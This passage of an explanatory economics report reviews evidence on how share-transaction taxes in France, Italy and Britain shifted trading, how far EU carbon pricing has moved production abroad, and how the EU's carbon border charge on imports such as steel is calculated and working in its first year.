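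Even 10% may overstate the fall in trading. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, point out that investors had known since March that the tax was coming, and that many bought early. Suppose daily trading in a share is normally 100 units, rises to 107 in the weeks before the tax, and settles at 98 under it. Trading has then fallen by 8% from its level just before the tax, but by only 2% from its normal level.

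One study matched 105 taxed French shares with 102 large British and German ones and followed both groups from November 2011 to December 2012. Compared with the matched shares, trading in the French ones was 7% higher between the March 2012 vote on the tax and the end of July, 15% lower in August, and about 2% lower from September to December. When the study used only June and July as the baseline, as earlier researchers had, it found a lasting fall of 9.7% in the same data.

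The 2% is not statistically different from zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 8%, so the official 10% is also possible. France also held presidential and parliamentary elections that spring, which could also have raised trading. Eichfelder and colleagues dropped the data from the vote in March to the last election and still found a rise before the deadline. Some of their other tests found a lasting fall of 10% to 14% among the less heavily traded shares, which would mean about 3% for all taxed shares. Gomber and colleagues, however, still found an effect six months after the start. A lasting reduction of between 3% and 10% seems most likely.

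Little of the lost trading seems to have moved to other markets for the same shares, as one would expect when the tax applies wherever a share is traded. An early version of Colliard and Hoffmann's work also covered private deals and trading venues that don't display orders, with similar results.

Investors did move into other companies' shares. Eichfelder and colleagues looked at untaxed Dutch, Luxembourg and smaller French companies that trade on the same exchange network as the taxed ones. Among the cheapest to trade, volume was about 29% higher in August than the British and German comparison would predict, and about 17% higher in the autumn. Volume in the others showed no clear change. When an investor replaces a French share with a Dutch one, France loses the tax, though the investor may well use the same broker and exchange. Such switching can also make studies that use these companies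 as the untaxed group overstate the fall in taxed trading. If 5 units of trading move from taxed shares to the comparison shares, the gap between them widens by 10.

In Italy, Coelho found no significant change in trading on exchanges, but private trading in Italian shares fell by 85% relative to Spanish ones. Private deals were taxed at twice the rate, so some of them probably moved onto the exchange, which would have hidden a fall in other trading there. Rühl and Stein compared Italian shares with British ones and also found no change in volume, but they thought investors might have adjusted before their data began.

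The most recent evidence concerns France's increase from 0.3% to 0.4% in April 2025. AMAFI compared 118 taxed French companies with 480 large companies in Germany, Spain, Italy and Britain, and estimates that the increase reduced trading by about 13%. Its members have an interest in a lower tax, and the result is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The baseline is also only six weeks long, and the increase took effect within days of the American tariff announcements that shook markets worldwide. AMAFI accepts that the tax may not be the only cause. It found no lasting change in volatility or in the gap between buying and selling prices, which it credits to the exemptions for market makers and day traders. The tax has probably lasted partly because the market still works well, which gives the government little reason to repeal it.

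### Rates and revenue

Tax Foundation (2026), an American think tank that is critical of these taxes, gives the rates as of June 2026:

| Country | Rate on share purchases | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.5%; 1.5% on transfers into depositary receipts | Three-year relief for newly listed companies, from November 2025 |
| France | 0.4% | Up from 0.3% in April 2025 |
| Italy | 0.2% on an exchange; 0.4% in private deals | Both doubled in January 2026 |

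The French government first expected €1.5 billion a year and collected between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017. Trading in the shares of the 105 taxed companies in Eichfelder and colleagues' sample totalled about €3 billion a day, or some €750 billion a year. A 0.2% tax on all of this trading would bring in €1.5 billion, so the tax reached roughly half of it. Even the highest common estimate of the fall in trading is about 20%, so most of the shortfall must come from trading that continued untaxed. Eichfelder and colleagues also attribute the shortfall to the exemptions and the use of derivatives.

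A tax that depends on the dealer rather than the share can also last. Switzerland still charges 0.15% on trades in Swiss securities and 0.30% on foreign ones, but only when a Swiss dealer takes part, an approach similar to Sweden's. The rates are far below Sweden's 2%, so a Swiss investor saves much less by using a foreign dealer than a Swedish investor did.

### The European proposal

In September 2011 the European Commission proposed a transaction tax for the whole European Union, with minimum rates of 0.1% on shares and bonds and 0.01% on the underlying value of derivatives. It forecast revenue of €57 billion a year. To limit flight, the Commission designed the tax to cover almost every kind of security, market and financial firm, so that investors would gain little by switching between them.

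The Commission chose to tax financial institutions according to where they were established, and to treat outside institutions as established in their trading partner's country. A New York bank trading with a German pension fund would count as German for that trade and owe the tax to Germany. To avoid the tax, a bank would have had to give up both its European office and its European customers.

EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, and by mid-2012 it was clear that the proposed tax would not get it. Eleven countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, then asked to go ahead without the others, and the EU's Council of Ministers let them do so in January 2013. Trading can move to more places to avoid a tax in eleven countries than a tax in 27, so the eleven asked for stronger protection against this. The Commission responded with a version of the British principle,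 under which a share or bond issued in one of the eleven would be taxable even if both parties to the trade were elsewhere. The rule did not cover privately traded derivatives.

Britain, which was not taking part, went to the EU's Court of Justice and argued that the tax would reach beyond the countries imposing it. The court dismissed the case in 2014 because the Council had only authorized the eleven countries to cooperate and had not yet adopted a tax.

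Negotiations among the eleven countries dragged on. Hemmelgarn and colleagues, who all worked at the Commission, describe disputes over whether revenue should go to the bank's country or the share issuer's, and over how to treat pension funds and short-term lending between banks. In 2014 ministers said they might exempt government bonds, since taxing them could raise the cost of public borrowing. According to the Tax Foundation, resistance from several member states halted the talks, and the Commission stated in its 2026 work program that it intends to withdraw the proposal.

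The fear of relocation thus strongly influenced the rules, and the rules against relocation led to the legal challenge. It is less clear that this fear caused the tax to fail. Most of the disputes that Hemmelgarn and colleagues list are about who would pay the tax and who would get the money.

### Listings and trading strategies

A tax can last partly because it spares the people most able to avoid it. France leaves day trading and most derivatives untaxed, which suit investors who trade often. A tax that has lasted could therefore still have driven away particular strategies or companies.

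There is some evidence that the French tax changed trading strategies. Colliard and Hoffmann found that taxed shares passed from short-term to long-term investors, and that modest average effects can hide large changes by individual traders. The move into Dutch and Luxembourg shares that were cheap to trade fits this pattern. Nobody has good figures on the use of derivatives to avoid the French tax. Eichfelder and colleagues can't identify it in their data, but they cite a 2012 paper in which the bank Credit Suisse noted that contracts for difference were already a common way around the British duty and should work for the French tax too.

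Share-trading taxes concern companies because they lower the price at which companies can sell shares. In Stulz's example, a permanent 0.5% tax that nobody can avoid lowers the share price by 3.5% if investors hold each share for two years and discount the future at 8%. If they hold it for ten years, the same formula gives a fall of about 0.9%. A company with frequently traded shares therefore has more reason to escape the tax, or to borrow instead of issuing shares.

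A company can't escape the tax by changing exchanges. A French company that moves its listing from Paris to Amsterdam is still French, so its investors still pay. To escape, it would have to move its registered office, with all the legal and tax consequences. A founder who expected to list one day could also set up the company elsewhere from the start.

The World Federation of Exchanges argues that transaction taxes discourage companies from listing, according to the trade news site Finadium. Its members, which run stock exchanges and related businesses, have a financial interest in the issue because exchanges earn money from listings and trading. The studies of the French and Italian taxes don't test the claim, since they measure trading in companies that are already listed. Governments seem to share the concern, though. Britain's relief for new listings followed an Irish exemption for smaller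 listed companies earlier in 2025.

France's list of taxed companies shows no sign that companies are leaving. It had 121 names for 2026, the same as the year before, according to Société Générale's *2026 French Financial Transaction Tax (FTT)* (2026). But the number also changes with share prices, because the tax applies only to companies with a market value above €1 billion, and the list can't include companies whose founders chose another country at the start.

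## How much production has left places that put a price on carbon?

Most studies have found that Europe has lost little or no heavy industry to its carbon price since 2005, whether they used trade figures, company accounts or emissions reports. But for most of the years they covered, the price was low and few factories paid it in full. Sweden's experience with its tax on brokers would suggest a larger loss, because most carbon prices also apply to a place. The British, French and Italian taxes apply to a share wherever it trades, but a steelmaker that moves from Germany to a country without a carbon price stops paying, even if it sells the same steel to the same German customers.

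### The price of a European permit

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps the greenhouse gases that power stations, heavy industry and airlines may emit in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each permit covers one tonne of CO2, or the amount of another greenhouse gas that causes the same warming. Governments give some permits to firms and auction the rest. Firms can trade permits, and once a year each firm must hand in enough to cover its emissions. The cap falls over time, which should make permits scarcer and more expensive.

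For more than a decade the price stayed low:

| Period | How firms got permits | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Almost all free | Very low by the end |
| 2008–2012 | About 90% free | €24 in 2008, €7 in December 2012 |
| 2013–2020 | Auctions by default, with free permits for industries thought likely to leave | €4 in 2013, rising steeply from 2018 |
| From 2021 | As before, under a cap that falls faster | €30 to over €80 during 2021, about €70 in 2024 |

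The EU had a surplus of permits because the early caps were loose, the 2008 recession cut output, and firms could also use credits from projects in poorer countries. Cameron and Garrone (2024), in *Carbon intensity and corporate performance*, put the surplus at about 2 billion permits at the start of 2013. The EU later held back 900 million permits from auction and, in 2019, set up a reserve to absorb the excess.

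Free permits mattered as much as the carbon price. At €14 a tonne, roughly the average price up to 2012, a factory that emitted 100,000 tonnes a year and got 90,000 free permits would have paid €140,000 instead of €1.4 million, so it would have had little reason to leave. Between 2008 and 2012 most industrial sectors got more free permits than they needed. A typical firm in those sectors could sell its surplus, which made the system more like a subsidy than a tax for that firm.

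Firms also paid indirectly, because power companies passed the price of permits on to their customers. An aluminum smelter could have spare permits and still face a higher electricity bill. The EU also let governments compensate some industries for their higher bills.

### Routes by which emissions rise elsewhere

A carbon price can raise emissions abroad through several routes, and each leaves its traces in different data.

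| Route | What happens | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost market share | Foreign rivals win orders from firms that pay | Trade figures |
| Relocated investment | Firms build or expand plants abroad | Company accounts, foreign investment records |
| Electricity trade | Power stations across the border generate more | Output of neighboring power stations |
| Cheaper fossil fuel | Lower demand cuts world prices, and people elsewhere burn more | Almost only in models |

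Some studies compare firms that pay a carbon price with similar firms that don't. They can't detect increases in emissions abroad caused by lower fuel prices, because a fall in the world price of coal affects both groups.

A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, either by spreading cleaner methods or by making people poorer, so that they buy less from other countries.

### Trade in goods

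Chen and colleagues combined 13 estimates from three studies of international trade and found an average effect of 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.03 to 0.09. One of the three studies, by Naegele and Zaklan, found no rise in Europe's net imports, measured either in money or in the carbon emitted to make the goods. Earlier work on cement, steel and aluminum found the same, but Wang and Kuusi used newer data on the carbon content of imports and found a small amount of leakage.

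Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for richer countries, reduced exports from countries with targets by 14% and increased the carbon in their imports from countries without targets by 8%. However, China had no target and was becoming a major exporter in the same years, so it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from everything else that favored Chinese industry.

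Researchers also use energy prices to test whether production moves, because energy prices have differed between countries for much longer than carbon prices have. These studies find that a 1% rise in a country's energy prices increases its net imports by 0.1% to 0.8%, but only in energy-intensive industries.

### Inside multinational companies

A company that already has plants on several continents can shift output without building anything. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in such companies, reasoning that if these didn't shift output, others probably wouldn't either. They used regional emissions data for 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, collected by the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that asks companies for their emissions on behalf of investors. Of these companies, 261 had at least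 one installation regulated by the European system.

The study calculated the share of each company's worldwide emissions that came from Europe, and how that share changed from year to year. If regulated companies had moved production out of Europe, their European share should have fallen faster than that of other companies, but the difference in the yearly change was never statistically significant. It ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 percentage points, depending on which companies were included. The result was the same for manufacturers that the European Commission considered likely to leave.

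The regulated companies' emissions in Europe fell by about half a million tonnes a year more than those of the other companies, or nearly 9% of what the average regulated company emitted there.

The paper estimates that leakage could have accounted for at most about 14% of the European reductions, or about 6% among companies that had emissions in Europe from the start. These limits are based on the share of each company's emissions that was in Europe, which has the advantage of removing the effect of a boom or slump across all of a company's plants. The paper's estimates in tonnes are much less precise. In the full sample, regulated companies' emissions outside Europe rose by 0.11 million tonnes a year relative to those of unregulated companies, against a fall of 0.52 million in Europe, which implies a leakage rate of about 20%. The rise could easily be due to chance, but the upper end of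 its 90% range is about 0.42 million tonnes, four-fifths of the fall in Europe. The data therefore support a finding that no displacement was detected better than they support a 14% ceiling.

The study includes a model that explains why a carbon price might even cut a company's emissions abroad. Let *γ* measure how easily the company can replace European production with production elsewhere, and *η* how strongly customers cut their purchases when its price rises. If the carbon price raises the company's average cost of production by 1%, then

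change in emissions outside Europe ≈ (*γ* − *η*)%

If *γ* is 3 and *η* is 2, emissions abroad rise by 1%, because the company shifts more work to its foreign plants than they lose through lower sales. If *γ* is only 1, perhaps because the foreign plants assemble parts made only in the company's European ones, emissions abroad fall by 1%, because the company sells less everywhere and its foreign plants shrink along with its European ones.

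The study tracks emissions within each company, so it can't detect sales lost to foreign rivals. It also has no data from before 2005, though carbon prices in the first three years were probably too low to have moved much production.

The permit price fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, so the researchers could check whether companies behaved differently at higher prices. European emissions responded to the price only when it was above about €10. Emissions outside Europe also fell at higher prices, though by less. The fall outside Europe was largest for companies whose foreign plants were in countries with weak climate policies. Some of these companies may have used cleaner methods developed in Europe at their foreign plants.

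### Where firms invest

Investment should respond to a carbon price before output does. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, used the German central bank's records of foreign investment by German multinationals. They matched companies regulated under the system with similar unregulated ones and compared how much each group invested outside the EU.

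The average effect on investment was −0.2%, with a standard error of 0.16. Koch and Basse Mama call the standard error large, so 0.16 presumably means 16%, which gives a 95% range from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. The best estimate is close to zero, but a fairly large movement in either direction would also fit the data. The study therefore does not show that investment did not move, although commentators often cite it as if it did.

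A small number of companies that needed less capital, and so could move more easily, increased their investment outside the EU by 52%, give or take 47 points. They emitted little and were not in energy-intensive industries, so they were not the firms climate policymakers were worried about. Hannover Messe's *Climate protection is not yet scaring industry away*, a trade fair's summary of the study, names mechanical engineering as the more mobile sector. Regulated companies as a whole also increased the number of their affiliates outside the EU by 28%, give or take 24 points. Koch and Basse Mama read this as preparation for a possible move later. Other researchers have cited their paper both for and against investment leakage, and it contains evidence for each.

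Borghesi, Franco and Marin found that the EU's emissions trading system slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries of Italian firms. It had a larger effect on production at their existing foreign subsidiaries, especially in industries that trade heavily.

aus dem Moore, Großkurth and Themann (2017), in *Multinational Corporations and the EU Emissions Trading System*, looked at the other side of the question, whether regulated firms were letting their European plants run down. They found accounts for 8,218 regulated firms, about 96% of the total, and followed the value of their buildings, machinery and equipment from 2005 to 2012. That value falls when a firm invests less than its equipment wears out. The system regulates installations only above a certain size, so they could compare regulated firms with similar ones that fell outside it.

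Regulated firms ended up with 11.1% more fixed assets than they would otherwise have had. The increase was only 1.3% for multinationals whose foreign firms were all in other industries. Multinationals that already owned a firm in the same industry outside Europe showed no shortfall, even though they could probably have moved production abroad most easily. The shortfall may not mean much, because it lost statistical significance in a broader sample.

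The 11% figure for assets is more robust, but it doesn't show that production stayed in Europe. A new furnace that burns less fuel adds to a firm's assets without increasing its output, and firms may have paid for some of this investment by selling permits they received for free. The figure is still evidence against the idea that regulated firms were running down their European plants.

Cameron and Garrone point out that studies comparing regulated firms with unregulated ones had to leave out the largest industrial firms, because all of them were regulated and there were no similar unregulated firms to compare them with. These studies therefore miss some of the largest emitters.

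The strongest evidence of investment leakage comes from China, where several cities and provinces opened pilot permit markets before the national one. Permits cost about $5 a tonne on average. Chen and colleagues report that within three or four years, regulated firms were opening more subsidiaries in other parts of China and abroad. Two studies found that regulated firms shifted emissions to sister companies in unregulated regions.

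It is surprising that such a low price had any effect. One possible reason is that moving between Chinese provinces costs less than leaving Europe, since the firm keeps the same currency and national law and most of its customers. Firms may also have expected the price to rise. The studies may also be partly measuring the effect of China's Belt and Road program, which encouraged foreign investment in the same years.

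### After permits became expensive

Almost all of this evidence comes from years when a permit cost less than €25. The Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024) includes years when permits cost much more. It matched German companies' worldwide emissions with their investment in factories outside the European market, and compared high emitters with low emitters before and after two reforms. For the reform that took effect in 2021, it compared 2021 and 2022 with the two years before.

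High emitters did not increase their investment outside Europe significantly more than low emitters did in either period. This is the most direct evidence on high prices, but it covers only two years, and new factories take longer than that to plan and build. The EU adopted the reform in March 2018, so companies could have reacted to the announcement before the comparison starts. Because the study compares high emitters with low ones, it would also miss a shift abroad by all German manufacturers at once.

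In 2005, 52% of the capital that German investors held in foreign factories was outside the European market, and by 2022 the figure was 68%. The Bundesbank says this shift can't simply be attributed to climate policy, since companies invest abroad for many reasons, such as growth in Asian markets. It also found that the heaviest emitters already had more capital outside Europe before the reforms, and it thinks many went there for cheaper energy.

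Other recent research has found more evidence of leakage. A 2024 study by Böschemeier and Jochem, cited by the Bundesbank, found that the cost of carbon abroad influences where German firms invest, especially those with high energy costs and strong competitors. Böning and co-authors found that regulated firms emitted less per unit of output in Europe while their emissions outside the EU increased. Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert, in *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, compared 48 African countries, which trade with different European countries to different degrees and host different European multinationals. Emissions rose more in countries with closer ties to the parts of Europe where carbon prices were high. They also found signs of leakage in data on individual companies.

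A rise in African emissions can't be converted into a leakage rate without knowing how many tonnes Europe saved, because a large percentage increase in a country that emits little may be small next to the reduction in Europe. But the result shows that a study of where German or Italian firms invest can miss leakage through trade or through companies based elsewhere.

### Electricity

Electricity is the clearest case of production moving across a border. A group of states in the northeastern United States runs the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit market for power stations. A utility there can avoid the cost of permits by buying electricity from a state outside the scheme. The customer gets the same product, and the power lines and power stations already exist. This is much like an American fund buying Ericsson shares in London, except that the capacity of the power lines limits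 how much electricity can be bought this way.

Chen and colleagues combined 60 estimates from four studies of American power markets. Overall, the rise in generation outside the regulated states was not quite statistically significant. The rise in coal-fired generation was small but significant. The estimate for other power stations, mostly gas-fired, was much larger but very uncertain.

The effect on emissions depends on which power stations take over. Suppose a coal plant in a regulated state emits one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant next door emits 0.4. If 100 megawatt-hours of generation move across the border, emissions fall by 100 tonnes on one side and rise by 40 on the other. All the production has left, but the leakage rate is 40% and total emissions fall by 60 tonnes. Gas was also getting cheaper at the time, and in one study this explained more of the switch than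 the permit market did.

The simulations consistently show large leakage from state-level schemes. One estimated 45% for California's permit market. Another, of the switch from coal to gas, estimated 42%, but according to that paper the true rate could be above 100%, because American mines exported coal that American power stations no longer burned.

This doesn't happen everywhere. In China, state-controlled companies run the power lines, so generators can't respond as easily to a price difference by selling across a provincial border.

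### What the models predict

Models that forecast the effects of carbon pricing mostly predict more leakage than researchers have found afterwards. Chen and colleagues collected 217 estimates from 25 modeling studies of permit markets. The estimated leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. The average is only a rough guide because the studies modeled different schemes.

Some of the variation comes from the type of model. General equilibrium models, which simulate every industry in the economy at once, gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than models that simulate a single sector, such as power, and hold the rest constant. The likely reason is that single-sector models tend to cover power and heavy industry, where leakage is highest, and leave out adjustments elsewhere that would reduce it. However, two earlier reviews found the opposite, so the result also depends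 on which studies a review includes.

Policy design has clearer effects. The predicted leakage rate fell by almost 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one simulation, leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort. Measures to prevent leakage, such as charges on imports or subsidies tied to output, cut the rate by about 9 points. Each extra dollar on the carbon price lowered the predicted rate by about a fifth of a point. The reviewers treat this as close to zero, but it would add up to about 10 points over a $50 increase.

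Modelled and measured leakage differ partly because they count different things. A model of the whole economy can include leakage through fuel prices, which comparisons between firms miss. Models also often leave out the free permits that European industry received. Both differences tend to make modelled leakage higher. But many models assume that capital can't move between countries, which lowers their estimates by ruling out the investment leakage that some studies of past policies found.

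### Does small mean harmless?

Free permits are the biggest obstacle to predicting the effects of a stricter levy from the European record, because the industries most likely to leave paid the least. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues say of their own result that free permits may have prevented leakage, or the price may have been too low to cause any. They can't distinguish these explanations with their data. The permits may also have been unnecessary. The managers whom Martin and colleagues interviewed mostly expected to stay, and the researchers concluded that the Commission had been more generous than necessary.

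Low prices are a problem even without free permits, because the decision to move is all-or-nothing. Take the plant from the first section, which would cost €4 million a year more to run abroad and €80 million to move, and has ten years of life left. Suppose it emits 150,000 tonnes a year. If it has to buy all its permits, its yearly bill and its best choice depend on the price like this:

| Permit price | Yearly bill | Best choice |
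|---|---|---|
| €20 | €3 million | Stay, and rebuild at home |
| €70 | €10.5 million | Stay, but build the replacement abroad |
| €100 | €15 million | Move now |

With free permits for 90% of its emissions, the plant would pay €1.5 million even at €100 a tonne, and would stay. A researcher who studied it between 2008 and 2014 would have correctly found no leakage, but that finding would not have shown what the plant would do at €100.

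Averages can also hide the firms that do move. Koch and Basse Mama found an overall effect close to zero, but a few mobile companies greatly increased their investment abroad.

A carbon price gives most manufacturers little reason to move, because energy is a small part of their costs and carbon is only part of the energy bill. Suppose a machine builder spends €100 million a year and emits 2,000 tonnes. At €80 a tonne it pays €160,000, or 0.16% of its costs, which is too little to justify leaving skilled workers and nearby suppliers. Firms that emit a lot would save more by moving, but their plants need a lot of capital and are expensive to move. Koch, quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, says this is why the effect on investment abroad was especially small in energy-intensive sectors. In some of these industries, such as cement,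 a few large producers also have enough market power to pass part of the carbon cost on to customers.

So the firms that can move easily mostly emit little carbon, which is why Koch and Basse Mama see limited potential for emissions to leak even though some investment did move. That is reassuring for the climate, but less so for a government that wants to keep jobs or tax revenue, since an engineering firm that emits very little can still take many jobs and a lot of tax revenue with it.

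The case that carbon prices drive little production abroad is weakest for heavy industry over the long run, once old plants need replacing. The Bundesbank's finding that heavy emitters already had more factories outside Europe suggests that energy costs affect where companies build, given enough time. A cement works that emitted 600,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and had to buy every permit at €80 would pay €48 million a year, which could easily exceed all its other costs. Free permits have so far kept European cement makers from paying anything like the full price, but the EU plans to withdraw them gradually from 2026 as its border charge replaces them.

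## What does a charge at the border do, and how is the European one working?

A border adjustment charges importers the levy that domestic producers pay, and in its full form also refunds the levy on exports. The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, gives no refund. It began in October 2023 with reporting only, and imports of the goods it covers have incurred a charge since 1 January 2026. Importers will not start paying until 2027, so the first year of charges is better evidence of the mechanism's design than of its effects.

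### Why a carbon price works better with a border charge

Two economists supplied most of the theory. In *International Externalities and Optimal Tax Structures* (1975), James Markusen found that a country harmed by pollution from home and abroad does best to tax its own polluters and put a tariff on imports of the polluting good. In *Should a Carbon Tax Be Differentiated Across Sectors?* (1996), Michael Hoel showed that such a country should charge all sectors the same carbon price if it can put tariffs on traded goods, but that the best price differs between sectors if it can't.

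Suppose a tonne of CO2 does €80 of damage wherever it is emitted, and steel costs €600 a tonne on the world market. Foreign mills emit 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, so their steel costs €760 with the damage included. A European mill emits 1.5 tonnes and spends €550 per tonne of steel on everything except carbon, so its steel costs €670 with the damage included. Europe should therefore use its own mill.

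| Policy | What European buyers pay | What the European mill needs to break even | Who makes the steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | €600 | €550 | European mill |
| Carbon price of €80 | €600 | €670 | Foreign mill |
| Carbon price of €80 and border charge of €160 | €760 | €670 | European mill |

With a carbon price alone, the mill closes and Europe gets steel that costs the world €90 more. The border charge keeps the mill open, and it also leads a builder for whom a tonne of steel is worth only €700 to use something else. That is the right outcome, because any extra steel Europe buys comes from abroad at a full cost of €760 a tonne.

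The best carbon price without a border charge follows from the leakage rate. Call the damage from a tonne of CO2 *D*, the carbon price *t* and the leakage rate *L*. Firms cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost them *t*. Each tonne cut at home lowers world emissions by only 1 − *L* tonnes, which is worth *D* × (1 − *L*). The country should raise its price until the cost of the last tonne equals that benefit:

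*t* = *D* × (1 − *L*)

With damage of €80 and leakage of 30%, the best price is €56. If a border charge brings leakage down to zero, the best price rises to €80. In the steel example, an import from a dirtier mill replaces every tonne of steel lost in Europe, so leakage is 133% and the formula gives a price of about −€27. Without a border charge, Europe would do better to subsidize its own mill than to tax it.

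Free permits work roughly like a subsidy for production. A steel mill gets more permits if it produces more, which holds down the price of steel and gives buyers little reason to use less.

The formula leaves out effects on world prices. A large importer can push down the price that foreign sellers receive, and Markusen's best tariff includes a component that exploits this. Exporting countries therefore have some reason to suspect a border charge even when the environmental argument for it is sound. A border charge also does not stop leakage through cheaper fossil fuel, because it applies only to goods that the taxing country imports.

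A border charge reduces what a firm saves by moving abroad. The plant in the first section owed €10 million a year in levy and would have spent €4 million a year more abroad, so its owner would have built the replacement abroad. If the plant sells 80% of its output in Europe, a full border charge would still collect €8 million a year from a plant abroad. Moving would then save €2 million a year and cost €4 million. It would be worthwhile only if more than 40% of the output went to customers outside Europe.

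### How the EU charges an import

The charge covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. A company that imports more than 50 tonnes a year of the first four combined must get authorization and declare the emissions embedded in its goods. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that electricity and hydrogen have no threshold. The Commission estimates in its review report, *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), that the 50-tonne rule exempts about 90% of importers while keeping 99% of the emissions in the scheme.

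The importer must hand in one certificate for each tonne of embedded CO2, after two deductions described below. The certificate price follows the auction price of EU permits, but the number of certificates isn't capped, so importers don't compete with European factories for a fixed supply of permits.

Measuring the emissions embedded in imports was the difficult part. The EU measures emissions from its own factories site by site, but it has no authority over sites abroad. Any border charge, including one on compute, needs a quantity that officials can assign to each import, so the Commission had to write a method for assigning emissions to a tonne of steel or cement. The method counts emissions from energy use and industrial processes up to the factory gate. It leaves out transport and disposal and, for steel, aluminum and hydrogen, emissions from generating the electricity used to make them.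 The Commission will consider adding those in 2027.

About 8% to 11% of importers reported actual emissions up to the middle of 2024, and 53% did in the second quarter of 2025. For consignments above 1,000 tonnes, the share rose from between 25% and 31% to over 90%. The increase seems at least partly due to the rules, which let importers use default values freely only for the first three quarters. Independent verification of the figures starts with the 2026 imports.

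Since January, importers have again been able to use either actual emissions or the default values that the Commission publishes for each product and country. A default is roughly the average for that country's producers, plus a mark-up. The mark-up is 10% for most goods in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, a summary by ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets. For fertilizer it is only 1% a year.

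The mark-up reduces what high-emission plants gain by using the default figure instead of reporting their own emissions. Suppose the average steel plant in a country emits 2.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. With a 10% mark-up, the default is 2.42. A plant that emits 1.8 will report its real figure, while a plant that emits 3 will use the default and avoid the charge on 0.58 tonnes. With a 30% mark-up, the default is 2.86 and the second plant avoids the charge on only 0.14 tonnes. The highest emitters still gain from using the default, but by less each year as the mark-up rises.

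The importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, net of rebates. This gives an exporting country a reason to introduce its own carbon price, because otherwise the EU collects the money. The Commission reports that 80 carbon pricing schemes now cover about 28% of world emissions, and it calls the border charge a catalyst for the growth in such schemes. The charge may have helped in countries that sell a lot to Europe, but many of the schemes predate it, and the report doesn't separate its effect from other causes.

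The other deduction is for free permits. A European steelmaker still gets most of its permits free, so charging imports for every tonne of CO2 would favor European steel. The importer therefore pays only for the emissions that a European producer would have had to buy permits for.

### The charge on a tonne of steel

Write *E* for the embedded emissions, *B* for the benchmark that sets how many free permits a European producer gets per tonne, *F* for the fraction of those permits the EU still gives out, and *P* for the certificate price. Then

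charge = (*E* − *F* × *B*) × *P* − carbon price already paid abroad

For example, an importer might buy a tonne of hot-rolled coil, the sheet steel used in pipes and car parts, from a blast furnace that emits 2.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The 2026 benchmark for that product and method is about 1.37 tonnes. The EU withdrew 2.5% of the free permits in 2026, so *F* is 0.975 and the importer can subtract 1.34 tonnes, leaving 0.86 tonnes to pay for. The price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36 per tonne of CO2 (S&P Global, *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e*, 2026), so the charge is about €65. If the producer had already paid €10 for each of its 2.2 tonnes of CO2, the charge would fall to about €43.

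The charge is less than €3 on steel from a cleaner furnace that emits exactly the benchmark amount. For now, the charge falls almost entirely on steel that is dirtier than the benchmark, but this will change as free permits are phased out. The next table follows the schedule in current law and keeps the price and benchmark at their 2026 levels.

| Year | Free permits remaining | Charge on steel at 2.2 tonnes of CO2 | Charge on steel at 1.37 tonnes of CO2 |
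|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €65 | €3 |
| 2028 | 90% | €73 | €10 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €113 | €50 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €138 | €76 |
| 2034 | 0% | €166 | €103 |

Flat steel imports cost an average of €668 a tonne in the first nine months of 2026. The charge on the dirtier steel is about 10% of that price today and would be about 25% in 2034.

The charges in the later rows may not take effect as scheduled. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to keep giving free permits until 2038, which would delay the full border charge, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). CemNet's *European Commission proposes a more pragmatic ETS* adds that producers would keep 15% of their free allocation from 2034 to 2037, and that from 2031 they would have to take part in plans to invest in cleaner production in Europe. Under that proposal the 2034 charge on the dirtier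 steel would be about €150. EU governments and the European Parliament expect to negotiate into 2027.

### The first year

The certificate price barely moved in the second quarter, at €75.28, and rose to €82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. The Commission will publish the fourth-quarter price on 4 January 2027 and switch to weekly prices after that. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, according to Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Importers must declare their 2026 emissions and hand in the certificates by 30 September 2027.

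The filing process has worked. Importers filed 10,483 declarations in the first week of January, covering 1.66 million tonnes of goods, 98% of which was iron and steel. These are Commission figures, reported in S&P Global's *EU CBAM hits the ground running then trips over fertilizer exemption* (2026).

The EU imported 15.5 million tonnes of flat and long steel between January and September 2026, 17.6% less than a year earlier, according to SteelOrbis' *EU's flats and longs imports fall in January-September 2026*. Most of the details suggest causes other than the border charge.

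Some of the fall is probably due to timing. Imports reached a record 37% of EU steel use in the last quarter of 2025 and then dropped to 23%, according to figures from the industry association Eurofer in SteelOrbis' *EUROFER*. Importers may have stocked up before the charge, much as investors bought French shares before the French tax. But by mid-January, S&P Global's analysts had found no strong sign of this in shipping data.

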